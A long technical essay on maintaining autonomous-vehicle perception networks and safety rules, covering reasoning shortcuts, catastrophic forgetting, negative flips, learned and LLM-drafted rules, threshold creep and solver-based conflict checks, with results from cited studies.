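If a rule tells a vehicle to stop for both pedestrians and red lights, the vehicle will still stop at a red light when its network classifies the light as a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the system reaches correct final answers through wrongly learned concepts. Tests of the final action cannot reveal the error, even if they include every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the rule requires the same action for both.

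The error can become dangerous when the rules change. In one of the paper's examples, a network confuses pedestrians with red lights, and developers reuse it in an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on with people in the road, even though the new rule is correct as written. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would also be misleading, because the network confuses them with red lights.

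More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Marconato and colleagues restate a theorem about networks flexible enough to learn any mapping from images to concepts. If at least one observed outcome is compatible with more than one combination of concepts, some such network makes no errors in its final answers but has unlimited error on the concepts. The error can be unlimited because the measure puts no upper bound on the penalty for confident mistakes. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network. Shortcuts appear in many benchmarks, but their frequency in real applications is hard to judge.

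The best measurements for repeated learning come from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a network, joined to the rules of arithmetic, to add pairs of handwritten digits. In the main condition, its only labels were the sums. The first task used four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Six ways of reading these five digits satisfy all four. For example, the network could read 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7. The second task used only odd digits. On new combinations, such as an odd digit with an even one, accuracy was only about 10 per cent.

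Another benchmark used pairs of computer-generated objects and tested whether a network could tell if they matched in colour, shape, both or neither. Each of its five tasks introduced new colours and shapes. Without concept labels, accuracy on new combinations was about 25 per cent. A network that had learned grey and red could later mistake green for one and blue for the other, and still judge correctly whether two objects matched.

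The researchers tried two remedies, concept labels and rehearsal. Concept labels tell the network what an example contains, such as "this digit is a 4". Rehearsal mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training for a new one. Standard rehearsal preserves the final answers, but it did not protect the concepts, even with concept labels. Concept accuracy stayed at roughly 20 to 50 per cent because each new task corrupted what the labels had taught. The researchers' own method, COOL, also stores the old network's probabilities for each concept and penalises the new network for departing from them. Compared with standard rehearsal, it raised concept accuracy by about 30 percentage points on the digits and 60 on the objects. Concept labels for 1 per cent of the training data, or about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects, were enough for most of the gain.

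Rehearsal alone can work if the rules and data prevent shortcuts. On a third benchmark of this kind, with nine addition tasks and no concept labels, concept accuracy was 81 per cent with standard rehearsal, 84 per cent with COOL and 7 per cent with plain retraining on each new task.

Digits and coloured blocks are much simpler than traffic, so it is still uncertain how many labels a driving network would need. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, offer some evidence from real dashcam images. Their network compares each input with a handful of labelled examples, and they report that it is significantly better at learning the right concepts.

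Developers can also look for ambiguity in the rules before training. A simple check is whether swapping two concepts leaves every outcome unchanged, as it does for "pedestrian" and "red light". However, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example that passes this check but still allows shortcuts, because exchanging several concepts in a longer cycle leaves every outcome unchanged.

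### When a rule compensates for the network

A fix based on a wrong diagnosis can appear to work for a long time. Suppose a perception network underestimates distances by a fifth, so it reports a pedestrian 25 metres away as 20 metres away. The rule is to brake at 20 metres, so the car brakes at a true distance of 25 metres, and passengers complain about needless stops. The developers blame the rule and lower its threshold to 16 metres. The car now brakes at a true distance of 20 metres, as intended, and the complaints end.

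Later, another team corrects the distance estimates, so the car now brakes at a true distance of 16 metres. At 12 metres per second (43 km/h), with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it needs 18 metres to stop. It would still be moving at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) when it reached the pedestrian. The car has become dangerous even though the network has improved on its own tests and the rule has not changed since the patch.

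Replaying the original complaint would have shown that either change alone was enough, and comparing reported with measured distances would have identified the network as the source of the failure. If the developers still need a temporary patch to the rule, they can record the network version and fault that the patch compensates for, so that they know to review the rule when they repair the network.

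Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, measured a related effect between learned components. They improved a network that estimates depth from two cameras, reducing its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. But the average precision of a car detector that used its output fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after they retrained the detector on the new estimates. The improved network was more accurate at close range but less accurate farther away, where most of the cars were. One pedestrian detector's precision fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. When Wu and colleagues left distant pedestrians out of that detector's training, switching to the better depth estimates raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20. These detectors could adapt to the new input through retraining, whereas a hand-written threshold stays the same until someone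 revises it.

The Bosch screw-fastening design carries the same risk, because Wickramarachchi and colleagues describe no step for deciding whether the network or the torque table caused a failure. If screws cross-threaded because the cameras measured the hole's position incorrectly, the system might retrain its network and also lower the torque limit. Retraining would stop the cross-threading, but the torque limit would remain needlessly low.

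## Retraining the perception network

When the replays indicate that the network is at fault and the developers have correct labels, they still have to decide how much of the network to change. In the construction-zone case, they might have a few thousand newly labelled images of cones and barriers, and a deployed network that handles most other scenes well. The update has to improve how the network recognises cones and barriers without making it worse on those other scenes.

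### Full retraining, fine-tuning or an added module

Full retraining starts from scratch on the old and new data together. Because the training data still includes pedestrians and traffic lights, the network is unlikely to forget them as it learns about cones. This approach needs the whole original dataset and the most computing time, and it produces a different network with its own mistakes. Fine-tuning continues from the deployed weights and trains on the new data. It is quicker and works even if the developers no longer have the old data. Developers can also leave the deployed weights unchanged and train only small added modules, called adapters. Removing an adapter restores the old network exactly, so a bad update is easy to reverse.

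Adapters add few weights but can change a network's behaviour a great deal. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two driving planners on recorded traffic, training them on seven groups of situations one after another. These networks turn a list of detected objects into a path, so the results apply to perception only by analogy. In Diffusion Planner, the adapters amounted to 0.6 per cent of the network's weights. Training them in sequence cut the planner's score in simulated driving from 0.82 to 0.32, whereas fine-tuning all the weights cut it to 0.54. In the other planner, PlanTF, adapters did less harm than full fine-tuning. When Diffusion Planner's adapters were trained on all seven groups at once, its score stayed at 0.82, so most of the drop came from training in sequence.

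### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of old abilities during new training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that it happens because the new task changes weights the old task depends on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error on the data it receives, so errors on absent data don't affect the adjustments.

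*CL3DOD* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a lidar detector. The detector learned to detect cars, trailers and construction vehicles in the first round, trucks, buses and pedestrians in the second, and motorcycles, bicycles, cones and barriers in the third. The table gives its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects without false alarms. The detector scored 81.6 on cars after the first round.

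| Method | Cars after round 2 | Pedestrians after round 2 | Cars after round 3 | Pedestrians after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.5 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Freezing the old detector and adding new outputs | 81.5 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| CL3DOD, which adds labels from the old detector | 80.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| Training on all classes so far, with full labels | 85.2 | 82.3 | 86.3 | 85.7 |

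The labelling partly caused the fall to zero. In each round, the labels covered only the new classes, so a car in a second-round scene counted as background and the detector learned to ignore it. A developer who labels only the cones in new construction-zone images would make the same mistake.

CL3DOD repairs this by running the old detector on the new scenes and adding its confident detections to the labels. This works well when the old detector is good, but like any automatic labelling, it can make old mistakes permanent. The method retained less on a second dataset, KITTI, where average precision on the old classes fell from 79.0 to 66.2 on the easiest test cases.

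### Replay, penalties and freezing

The strongest recent evidence for replay, the rehearsal of stored examples that Marconato and colleagues used, comes from robots. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, one task after another. On one set of tasks, the model Pi0's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points when it trained on new data alone. With replay of 1,000 stored samples per task, about a fifth of the data, the rate did not fall. With replay of only 2 per cent of the data, large pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points on average, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50.

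Replay protects only what the developers stored. In experiments by Li and colleagues, training on one group of situations, labelled "stationary", did most of the damage to Diffusion Planner's performance. Replay prevented nearly all of this damage when that group came last in the training order, but when it came first, replay could not help because the team had stored no data from before deployment, and performance collapsed. Developers therefore need to store a sample of the original training data before the first update and deliberately include rare hazards in it. If one image in 100,000 shows a person in a wheelchair at night, a random sample of 1,000 images will almost certainly contain none.

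The second remedy, elastic weight consolidation, needs no stored images. It adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = loss on the new data + (λ ÷ 2) × sum over all weights of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

The first term is the loss on the new task. The squared difference in the second term measures how far each weight has moved from its value after the old task. The importance estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. If a weight moves by 0.1, an importance of 100 adds 0.5λ to the loss, while an importance of 1 adds only 0.005λ. Training can therefore change the weights that the old task hardly uses with little penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the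 important weights. When they penalized changes to all weights equally, the network could not learn the new task properly.

The weak point is the estimate of a weight's importance, which is based on how strongly the loss on old examples would react to a change in that weight. Liu and Chang (2026) show in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that this reaction almost vanishes where the network is confident and correct. For the weights that produce the score of the correct class, each old example contributes in proportion to (1 − confidence)². That factor is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.60 but 0.0001 at 0.99, so the more confident example contributes 1,600 times less, other things being equal. The penalty can therefore leave the network's most reliable abilities nearly unprotected. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the network's scores when calculating importance, which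 makes confident correct answers count heavily, and report much less forgetting. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a correction that also covers losses other than classification, which detectors need because they estimate positions as well as classes.

In the robot experiments, the original penalty hardly helped. It reduced Pi0's performance drop on earlier tasks from 70 to 61 points but slightly increased that of a second model, GR00T N1.5, from 75 to 77.

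Freezing parts of the network protects old abilities but limits new learning. In the lidar experiment, the frozen detector kept its precision on cars in the second round but learned almost nothing about pedestrians, presumably because its fixed layers did not extract the features that distinguish them. Car detection also got worse in the third round, although the old weights had not changed, possibly because false detections from the new outputs displaced correct ones. Developers can also protect only some layers. Wu and Huang (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems*, do this for fleets that learn together, because some layers forget more easily than others. They conclude that some degradation still builds up over a system's long life, so they add a recovery step.

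A method that works for one series of updates may not work for the next. *KROMA* (2026) tested detectors that adapt during driving, varying the order in which new conditions appeared. Precision deviated from its average by 9.67 points for existing methods and by 2.95 for the paper's own method. Replay, penalties and freezing also lack formal guarantees, so developers still have to re-validate the updated model, as *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) points out.

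### When a better average hides new errors

Suppose developers run the old and new networks on the same 100,000 frames. The old network makes 5,000 errors and the new one makes 4,000, so accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. Comparing the two networks' outputs frame by frame gives more detail than these totals.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 93,000 | 2,000 |
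| Old network wrong | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The update fixed 3,000 errors and introduced 2,000, so half of the new network's 4,000 errors are regressions. These may also be worse than the errors they replaced. Suppose 1,000 of the frames show a pedestrian at night, and the old network was wrong on 50 of them. If 200 of the new errors fell on these frames, the error rate for pedestrians at night could rise from 5 to 25 per cent, and overall accuracy would still be 96 per cent.

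Researchers call such newly wrong cases negative flips, and they are common. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) compared an image classifier with a successor that had learned additional classes. On the original classes, the error rate fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent, yet 6.14 per cent of the images were newly wrong. The successor must therefore have corrected about 9.4 per cent, or roughly three images for every two it newly got wrong. The newly wrong images make up 8.2 per cent of those the old classifier had got right. Reports use both denominators, so readers need to check which one applies.

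The successor in that comparison was a newly trained network, so full retraining does not avoid the problem. As part of their remedy, Ricci and colleagues train the new network to imitate the old one only on examples the old one classified correctly. In a test with networks of the same design, their method cut newly wrong cases from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent with almost no change in overall error.

For driving, Li and colleagues counted scenarios that the deployed planner passed and the updated one failed. To pass, the simulated car had to complete 20 seconds without causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, going the wrong way or making too little progress. These are the results after all seven groups, with "stationary" last.

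| Update | Diffusion Planner (48 of 56 passed before) | PlanTF (32 of 56 passed before) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 14 lost, 3 gained | 19 lost, 4 gained |
| Adapters only | 28 lost, 2 gained | 12 lost, 4 gained |
| Adapters with replay | 1 lost, 2 gained | 9 lost, 5 gained |

With adapters alone, Diffusion Planner failed 58 per cent of the tests it had previously passed, and replay reduced that to 2 per cent. Li and colleagues caution that their training recipe may partly explain the collapse. However, PlanTF, which did not collapse, still failed 28 per cent of the tests it had previously passed, even with replay.

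The overall pass rate can also change little while many individual results change. In the main series of updates to PlanTF, each update changed an average of 26 to 29 per cent of results on scenarios outside the group being learned, either from pass to fail or the reverse, depending on the method. The net fall in the pass rate was between 0.6 and 6 percentage points. Some of these changes are due to chance. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Errors that arise by chance still matter because the company releases one particular network, but developers need to know how often results change by chance before they blame the new data for a regression.

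*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that predicts which cases an update to a language model will break, and found none that worked in every setting it tested. The dependable way to find these cases is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs.

### Training a detector on rule violations

Ordinary training treats a missed parked car and a missed pedestrian as similar errors, although only one of them may cause a crash. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) instead train the detector on what happens to the vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for the results of its actions. This method suits the task because ordinary training would need to calculate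 how a small change in each weight affects the score, which it cannot do through a simulator or a hand-written controller.

Each simulated run lasts 100 steps of a tenth of a second. At every step, the detector draws its output at random according to its own probabilities, so that training explores different detections. A controller sets the car's acceleration from these detections, the simulator moves the traffic, and four rules score the true positions:

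- Collision: the square of the car's speed at impact.
- Clearance: the number of metres by which the gap to an object ahead falls short of a safe braking distance.
- Needless braking: the deceleration when the road ahead is clear.
- Progress: the shortfall in acceleration when the car could safely speed up.

The algorithm then finds wrong detections that led to a violation, and trains the detector towards the correct answer in proportion to the violations from that moment to the end of the run. A dangerous mistake therefore gets a stronger correction than a harmless one. Developers can combine this with a conventional reward for accurate detection:

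total reward = β × perception reward + (1 − β) × rule reward

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Blaming the detector for every violation is fair only if the controller is faultless. Fan and colleagues prove that theirs breaks no rule when it receives true positions, under assumptions such as that no new object enters the lane between steps. Developers of a real vehicle would first need the kind of diagnosis that Wan and colleagues describe.

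The team trained three versions in clear weather and tested them on a different map in clear weather and in fog. Lower violation scores are better.

| Training reward | Violations, clear | Violations, fog | Accuracy on scored objects, clear | Accuracy on other objects, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 106 | 479 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Rules only | 76 | 129 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Both | 102 | 164 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

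The totals add squared speeds to distances and accelerations, so their size has no physical meaning. The collision score is easier to interpret. In fog, it fell from 304 with the perception reward to 47 with the rule reward. The car's scores for needless braking and poor progress were also close to zero, so it did not lower its collision score by refusing to move. Each result is a single figure, with no spread reported across repeated training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

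The last two columns show the danger of training for a score. The rules count only objects ahead in the car's own lane, so a cyclist in the next lane does not affect the score until one of them merges into the other's lane. Training on the rules alone improved detection of the objects they count but, in clear weather, worsened detection of all others. Adding the perception reward restored accuracy on the other objects but removed most of the safety gain in clear weather. In fog, training on the rules improved detection of both groups, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

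The score is easier to cheat outside a simulator. CARLA supplies the true position of every object, so the score still accounts for a pedestrian whom the detector misses. If a developer calculated violations from the car's own detections, missing the pedestrian would produce a perfect score, and training would reward the detector for the mistake. Scores from road driving therefore need labels from people or from sensors that the detector does not use. A detector trained this way may also learn to compensate for one particular controller, much as the lowered braking threshold compensated for wrong distance estimates. Fan and colleagues reduce this risk by always training towards the true position.

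### What to check before accepting a new network

Before accepting an update, developers need accuracy results for each hazard class in each condition, such as pedestrians at night or cones in rain, rather than a single overall figure. The detector that Fan and colleagues trained on rules alone found 84 per cent of scored objects in clear weather but only 28 per cent in the densest fog. Each combination also needs enough cases. If a network makes no errors in 100 independent encounters, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so at ten frames a second, one pedestrian missed for two seconds accounts for 20 errors. Li and colleagues detected no change in Diffusion Planner with replay on 56 scenarios, but on 630 scenarios it scored 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the deployed version.

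Developers have to identify newly wrong cases by comparing the retrained network with the version now in service. Research on forgetting usually compares a network with itself just after it learned each task. By that measure, PlanTF's driving score fell by only 0.007 on average, yet it ended 0.135 below the deployed planner's, because most of the decline occurred while PlanTF was learning each group. People can then review the newly wrong cases in order of severity. A developer might reasonably reject an update that misses a few pedestrians the deployed version detected, even if it corrects hundreds of misread signs.

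A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. About 80 per cent of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If only 70 per cent are, the network is overconfident, which affects any rule with a confidence threshold. Retraining can disturb calibration even when every label stays the same, and some remedies for regressions shift confidence deliberately. Ricci and colleagues, for example, give new classes a bonus during training and remove it afterwards, which lowers the network's confidence in those classes. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for each class and condition.

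Finally, developers should keep some rare events out of training. If the network has trained on a recorded near miss, passing a test on the same recording may show only that it has memorised the scene. Developers need to hold out whole events, since two frames from one event are nearly identical. Li and colleagues kept high-speed driving out of their updates so that they could test on it. With replay, Diffusion Planner forgot little of the seven groups, but its average error in predicting the path at high speed rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that rise came with the first update, when a change in how the team handled the weights may have contributed.

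If developers have only six recordings of closed construction zones, for example, holding two out for testing removes a third of the training data and leaves a very small test set. They can instead train six trial networks, each on five of the recordings, and test each network on the recording left out. These trials show whether the training method generalises to a new construction zone. However, the released network is trained on all six recordings, so it remains untested on an unseen zone.

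## Revising the rules and detecting drift

If the replays show that the network described the scene correctly but the vehicle still did the wrong thing, the rules need to be revised. Nobody has to collect training images, and the change may be a single line. The difficulty is predicting how the new rule will interact with the others and how dozens of such repairs will affect the whole rule base.

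### Expert edits and recalibrated limits

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds every rule revision from four basic edits. The table shows them applied to an invented rule, "stop if there is an object in the lane".

| Edit | Example | What improves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | Stop only if the object is also taller than 15 cm | Fewer needless stops | The car drives over a metal bar |
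| Add an exception | Do not stop for a plastic bag | Fewer needless stops | The bag has something heavy in it |
| Remove a condition | Drop the height condition again | Fewer missed hazards | The car stops for wet leaves |
| Add another rule | Also stop if a ball rolls towards the lane | Fewer missed hazards | The car stops for balls behind a fence |

Complaints about needless stops lead to added conditions and exceptions, and near misses lead to the other two edits. If a log contains most of the needless stops but few of the near misses, the rules will gradually cover fewer hazards, even if every edit is a reasonable response to the report that prompted it.

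Engineers can also keep a rule's structure and recalibrate a number in it, as in Bosch's proposed torque reduction. This is easiest to defend when the number follows from something measurable. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second must be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, braking takes about 19 metres. If fleet records show that cars with worn tyres decelerate at only 5 metres per second squared, the distance becomes 22.5 metres. A reviewer can check both the measurement and the formula.

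When engineers set a threshold by adjusting it until complaints fell, their successors cannot tell which hazards the old value guarded against. One example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers built its logic by hand over many years. By the time of *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), it contained many parameters that they had tuned to varying extents, and rules of thumb whose justification they had lost.

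### Rules learned from examples

Inductive logic programming finds rules automatically. Engineers supply predicates and examples of dangerous and safe cases. A solver searches for short combinations of predicates that hold in the dangerous examples and not in the safe ones. The result is an ordinary rule that people can read before deploying it.

Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, applied the method to runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. A language model translated 300 accident and incident reports into predicates, and a model that interprets images did the same for routine airport traffic. Both models make mistakes, so the procedure filters their output:

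1. The solver takes each report together with one routine scene and looks for a rule that separates them. If it finds none, the procedure discards the pair.
2. The procedure adds the remaining pairs one at a time. It keeps an addition only if some set of rules still classifies everything accepted so far correctly.
3. It deletes any rule that explains less than a fifth as many incidents as the best-supported rule.

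Fifteen rules remained, including one that warns of a collision if an aircraft is landing on a runway that another is crossing. On 44 dangerous and 44 safe test examples, the rules detected 39 of the dangerous cases and raised almost no false alarms. When the solver ran only once, on unfiltered data, its rules detected about 15 of the dangerous cases.

The 13 predicates were sufficient to cover the five missed cases, because Wang and colleagues used them to write rules by hand that classified all 88 examples correctly. The last filter may be partly responsible for the misses. It is meant to remove rules that rest on errors in the reports, but it may also remove rules for rare kinds of collision, which have few reports to support them. Wang and colleagues prove that, before this filter, the rules cover every dangerous example the procedure accepted. After it, they can guarantee only that the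 rules flag none of the accepted safe examples, which matters less for a vehicle than covering the dangerous ones.

The solver can also start from experts' rules. Ma and colleagues revised the safety rules of simulated household robots, using 100 recorded tasks that people labelled safe or unsafe. Unsafe tasks included carrying liquid near electronics. The experts' rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe tasks. The revised rules missed 3 and raised 4 false alarms. These counts cover every unsafe task in the dataset, so they probably include tasks that the method had learned from. In a separate trial, the method learned from 70 per cent of the tasks and was tested on the other 30 per cent. It found 89 per cent of the unsafe tasks in the test set, and a fifth of its alarms were false.

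Learned edits can also make rules much worse. In a second experiment, on software agents that run computer code, the experts' rules caught 37 of 38 dangerous programs but raised 31 false alarms. The full method caught all 38 with 2 false alarms. A simplified version, which chose predicates without the logic solver, removed all 31 false alarms but missed 26 of the dangerous programs. The procedure accepts an edit only if it improves the score on the training examples, so the developers would have seen only rising scores until they tested the rules on other programs.

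Ma and colleagues rank candidate rules by F1, which weights missed hazards and false alarms equally, and break ties in favour of fewer false alarms. A vehicle developer would have to give missed hazards much more weight.

Some methods need no dangerous examples. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) uses only examples of correct driving to learn rules that pair a condition with an expected action, such as eventually stopping when the car approaches a stop sign. Such examples are plentiful, but they do not show which departures from correct driving are dangerous, so the method needs additional constraints to keep its rules from becoming too loose or too strict.

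### Rules drafted by language models

Language models can propose rules for situations that the fleet has not yet encountered. The method in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) starts from a goal in plain language, such as merging into heavy traffic. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, lists conditions for reaching the goal, merges duplicates and translates each condition into logic. It also judges which conditions are necessary and which combinations are sufficient, based on a list of German traffic rules and physical principles, part of which ChatGPT wrote. In the design, a verification stage then checks the drafts' syntax, their consistency with the existing rules and their effect on required safety properties.

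For the merging goal, the model reduced eight conditions to four and labelled all four together as sufficient. For keeping a constant speed on a motorway, it reduced eight to six and labelled two sets as sufficient. Both sets include control of the vehicle, a legal speed and enough tyre grip. The first also requires that there are no obstacles, and the second that traffic conditions do not change suddenly. The second set would allow a car to hold its speed with a broken-down lorry in its lane if the lorry had been there for a while. A syntax check would not catch this error because the set is well formed.

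Errors also arose in translation. "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" became a rule that a car does not collide if it keeps safe distances in front and behind and does not change lanes. This rule cannot apply to a merge, because merging is a lane change. "Sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" became a rule that distances are safe whenever traffic is not dense, which is false if one car tailgates another on an otherwise empty road. Together the two rules imply that a car cannot collide if traffic is not dense and it does not change lanes. A reviewer who read the rules separately could easily miss this.

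Rehan and colleagues report results only for the drafting and leave using automated solvers to detect conflicts with existing rules for future work. Their two scenarios therefore show that a language model can produce a useful first list, but they don't show whether the checks would catch its mistakes.

In *NEUROSYMLAND*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the rules of a system that chooses landing sites for drones, and measured the result. A network labels the regions of a camera image as paved area, grass, water, person and so on, and ordinary software calculates relations such as "near to". Rules then determine which regions are hazardous. OpenAI's o3 model drafted these rules from experts' instructions. The experts first confirmed that the predicates for the practice scenes were correct, so any wrong decision had to come from the rules. They then ran the draft, looked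 at which rules had produced each wrong decision, described the fault in words, and had the model redraft the rules. Once the experts accepted a version, it stayed fixed, and the language model was not used in flight.

The system chose a safe landing point in 61 of 72 simulated scenes that the team had not used to build the rules. The best of four competing systems did so in 57, and a version with true-or-false rules instead of probabilistic ones did so in 58. Differences of three or four scenes could be due to chance. The probabilistic rules also left less room in the tightest cases. The nearest obstacle was within 28 pixels in a fifth of their successful landings, compared with within 41 pixels for the true-or-false rules.

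Most of the remaining failures came from wrong predicates. In one scene, the network labelled the paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paved area, and revising the rules could not have fixed these errors. Evaluating the rules took only 20 of the 1,043 milliseconds that the system needed for each image, so a developer could run old and new rule sets side by side with little added processing time.

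### Creeping thresholds

Revisions can add up to rule drift, whoever or whatever writes them. For example, a threshold creeps when each revision moves it slightly in the same direction. In the earlier example of a fleet that stops for pedestrians, raising the stopping threshold from 5 to 10 per cent would have doubled the near misses. The developers might never approve that change in one step, but if they respond to complaints by raising the threshold a tenth of its current value every quarter, it reaches 10.7 per cent after two years.

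An approval test can permit the same slide in performance as a whole. Suppose a revision passes if its failure rate is at most 2 per cent higher than its predecessor's. After 12 revisions that each use the full allowance, the failure rate relative to the approved baseline is

1.02 × 1.02 × … (12 times) = 1.02¹² ≈ 1.27

The last version is about 27 per cent worse than the baseline, although every revision passed. Testing each version against its predecessor is also a poor way to detect the individual 2 per cent declines. If developers test each version separately, they need about 14,000 failures of each version before a 2 per cent difference is statistically significant (at the one-sided 5 per cent level), but only about 100 for the accumulated 27 per cent.

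Drug regulators call this kind of decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, measuring the share of sick patients the software identifies and the share of healthy ones it clears. Each proposed update worsened one measure by 2.5 percentage points and improved the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that worsened alternated from one update to the next. The approval test allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved. When the test compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended well below their starting values.

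Comparing updates only with the original version had a different weakness. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The software soon became much better than the original, so even an update much worse than the current version could pass, and the policy did little better than approving everything. Feng and colleagues prevented the decline by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and by limiting the total risk of wrong approvals.

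Developers of a rule base should therefore compare each revision with both its predecessor and the approved baseline. A system that has become 20 per cent safer than its baseline could still lose the whole gain in steps of 2 per cent without failing either comparison. Also comparing each revision with the best earlier version would detect this decline.

### Accumulated exceptions, conflicts and masked rules

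An exception is usually added to resolve one complaint, but it applies to every similar case afterwards. In a worked example by Ma and colleagues, a rule against network access blocked nine harmless scripts that fetched software packages, so the method exempted all such scripts. The exemption fitted the 25 examples, but it would also cover a harmful script of the same type. Many exceptions together can remove much of a rule's protection. A reviewer might accept an exception to "stop if there is an object in the lane" that wrongly covers one real obstacle in 500, but with 20 such exceptions, each covering different obstacles, the car would ignore 4 per cent of real obstacles.

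Two rules conflict if they require incompatible actions in the same situation. For example, one rule might require a car to pull over for an ambulance, while another forbids the car from entering a cycle lane. The conflict may go unnoticed until an ambulance approaches on a road where the cycle lane is the only free space.

One rule can also mask another, preventing it from ever taking effect. Suppose the car works through its rules in order and obeys the first that applies. An old rule limits it to 10 km/h near road workers. After an incident, engineers try to make the car more cautious by adding a higher-priority rule that limits it to 30 km/h in construction zones. If the system recognises road workers only inside construction zones, the old rule never determines the speed again, even though both rules look sensible.

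### When a predicate changes its meaning

As in the screw robot example, retraining can change the effect of a rule that nobody edited, for instance by changing what a predicate means. Suppose a car must slow to 20 km/h when "pedestrian ahead" is true, and may pass cyclists at 40 km/h. The approved network was trained on images in which a person pushing a bicycle was labelled a pedestrian. Later, the labelling team decides that anyone with a bicycle is a cyclist, and the developers retrain the network on the new labels. They test both networks on 1,000 scenes with one person in each.

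| | Old network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian ahead" is true for people on foot (940 scenes) | 920 | 930 |
| "Pedestrian ahead" is true for people pushing a bicycle (60 scenes) | 50 | 5 |
| Scenes in which the car slows to 20 km/h | 970 | 935 |
| Correct according to the labels in force at the time | 97.0% | 98.5% |

The retrained network scores better because it classifies 55 of the 60 people with bicycles as cyclists, as the new labels require. But the car now passes those 55 people at up to 40 km/h, whereas the old version slowed down for 50 of the 60. The text of the rule has not changed, so a review of rule edits would not reveal this. The change is also hard to see in the number of scenes in which the car slows down, which has fallen by less than 4 per cent.

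Developers can detect the shift by running both networks on the same recordings and comparing the truth values they give each predicate, separately for each type of person or object. They also need a fixed set of examples for each predicate, labelled according to the definition the rule's author intended. If the labelling team changes the definition, somebody has to review every rule that uses the predicate.

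Changing the thresholds at which a perception system declares a predicate true can have the same effect as retraining it. In the Bosch design, Wickramarachchi and colleagues would also let the system adapt these thresholds, and the expert review would not cover those changes either.

### Checks by solvers and protected limits

Automated solvers such as Z3 can find conflicts and masked rules. A solver searches for values that make a set of logical statements true together, or proves that there are none. Thirty true-or-false predicates have about a billion possible combinations, but a solver can rule out large groups of them at once instead of testing each one. To check for conflicts, engineers ask whether any situation triggers two rules with incompatible actions. To check whether a rule is masked, they ask whether there is any situation in which that rule determines the action. In the construction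 example, the solver would prove that no such situation exists for the old speed limit, provided that engineers had encoded how the system recognises road workers.

Engineers have to check the rules against each dangerous situation, because a general consistency test can miss a contradiction. The two rules in the merging example imply that a car in light traffic cannot collide as long as it keeps its lane. But a car does collide if it cannot avoid an obstacle. A solver that checks whether these statements can all be true together will find no contradiction, because they are all true on an empty road. The contradiction appears only when engineers specify light traffic, a car that keeps its lane and an obstacle it cannot avoid.

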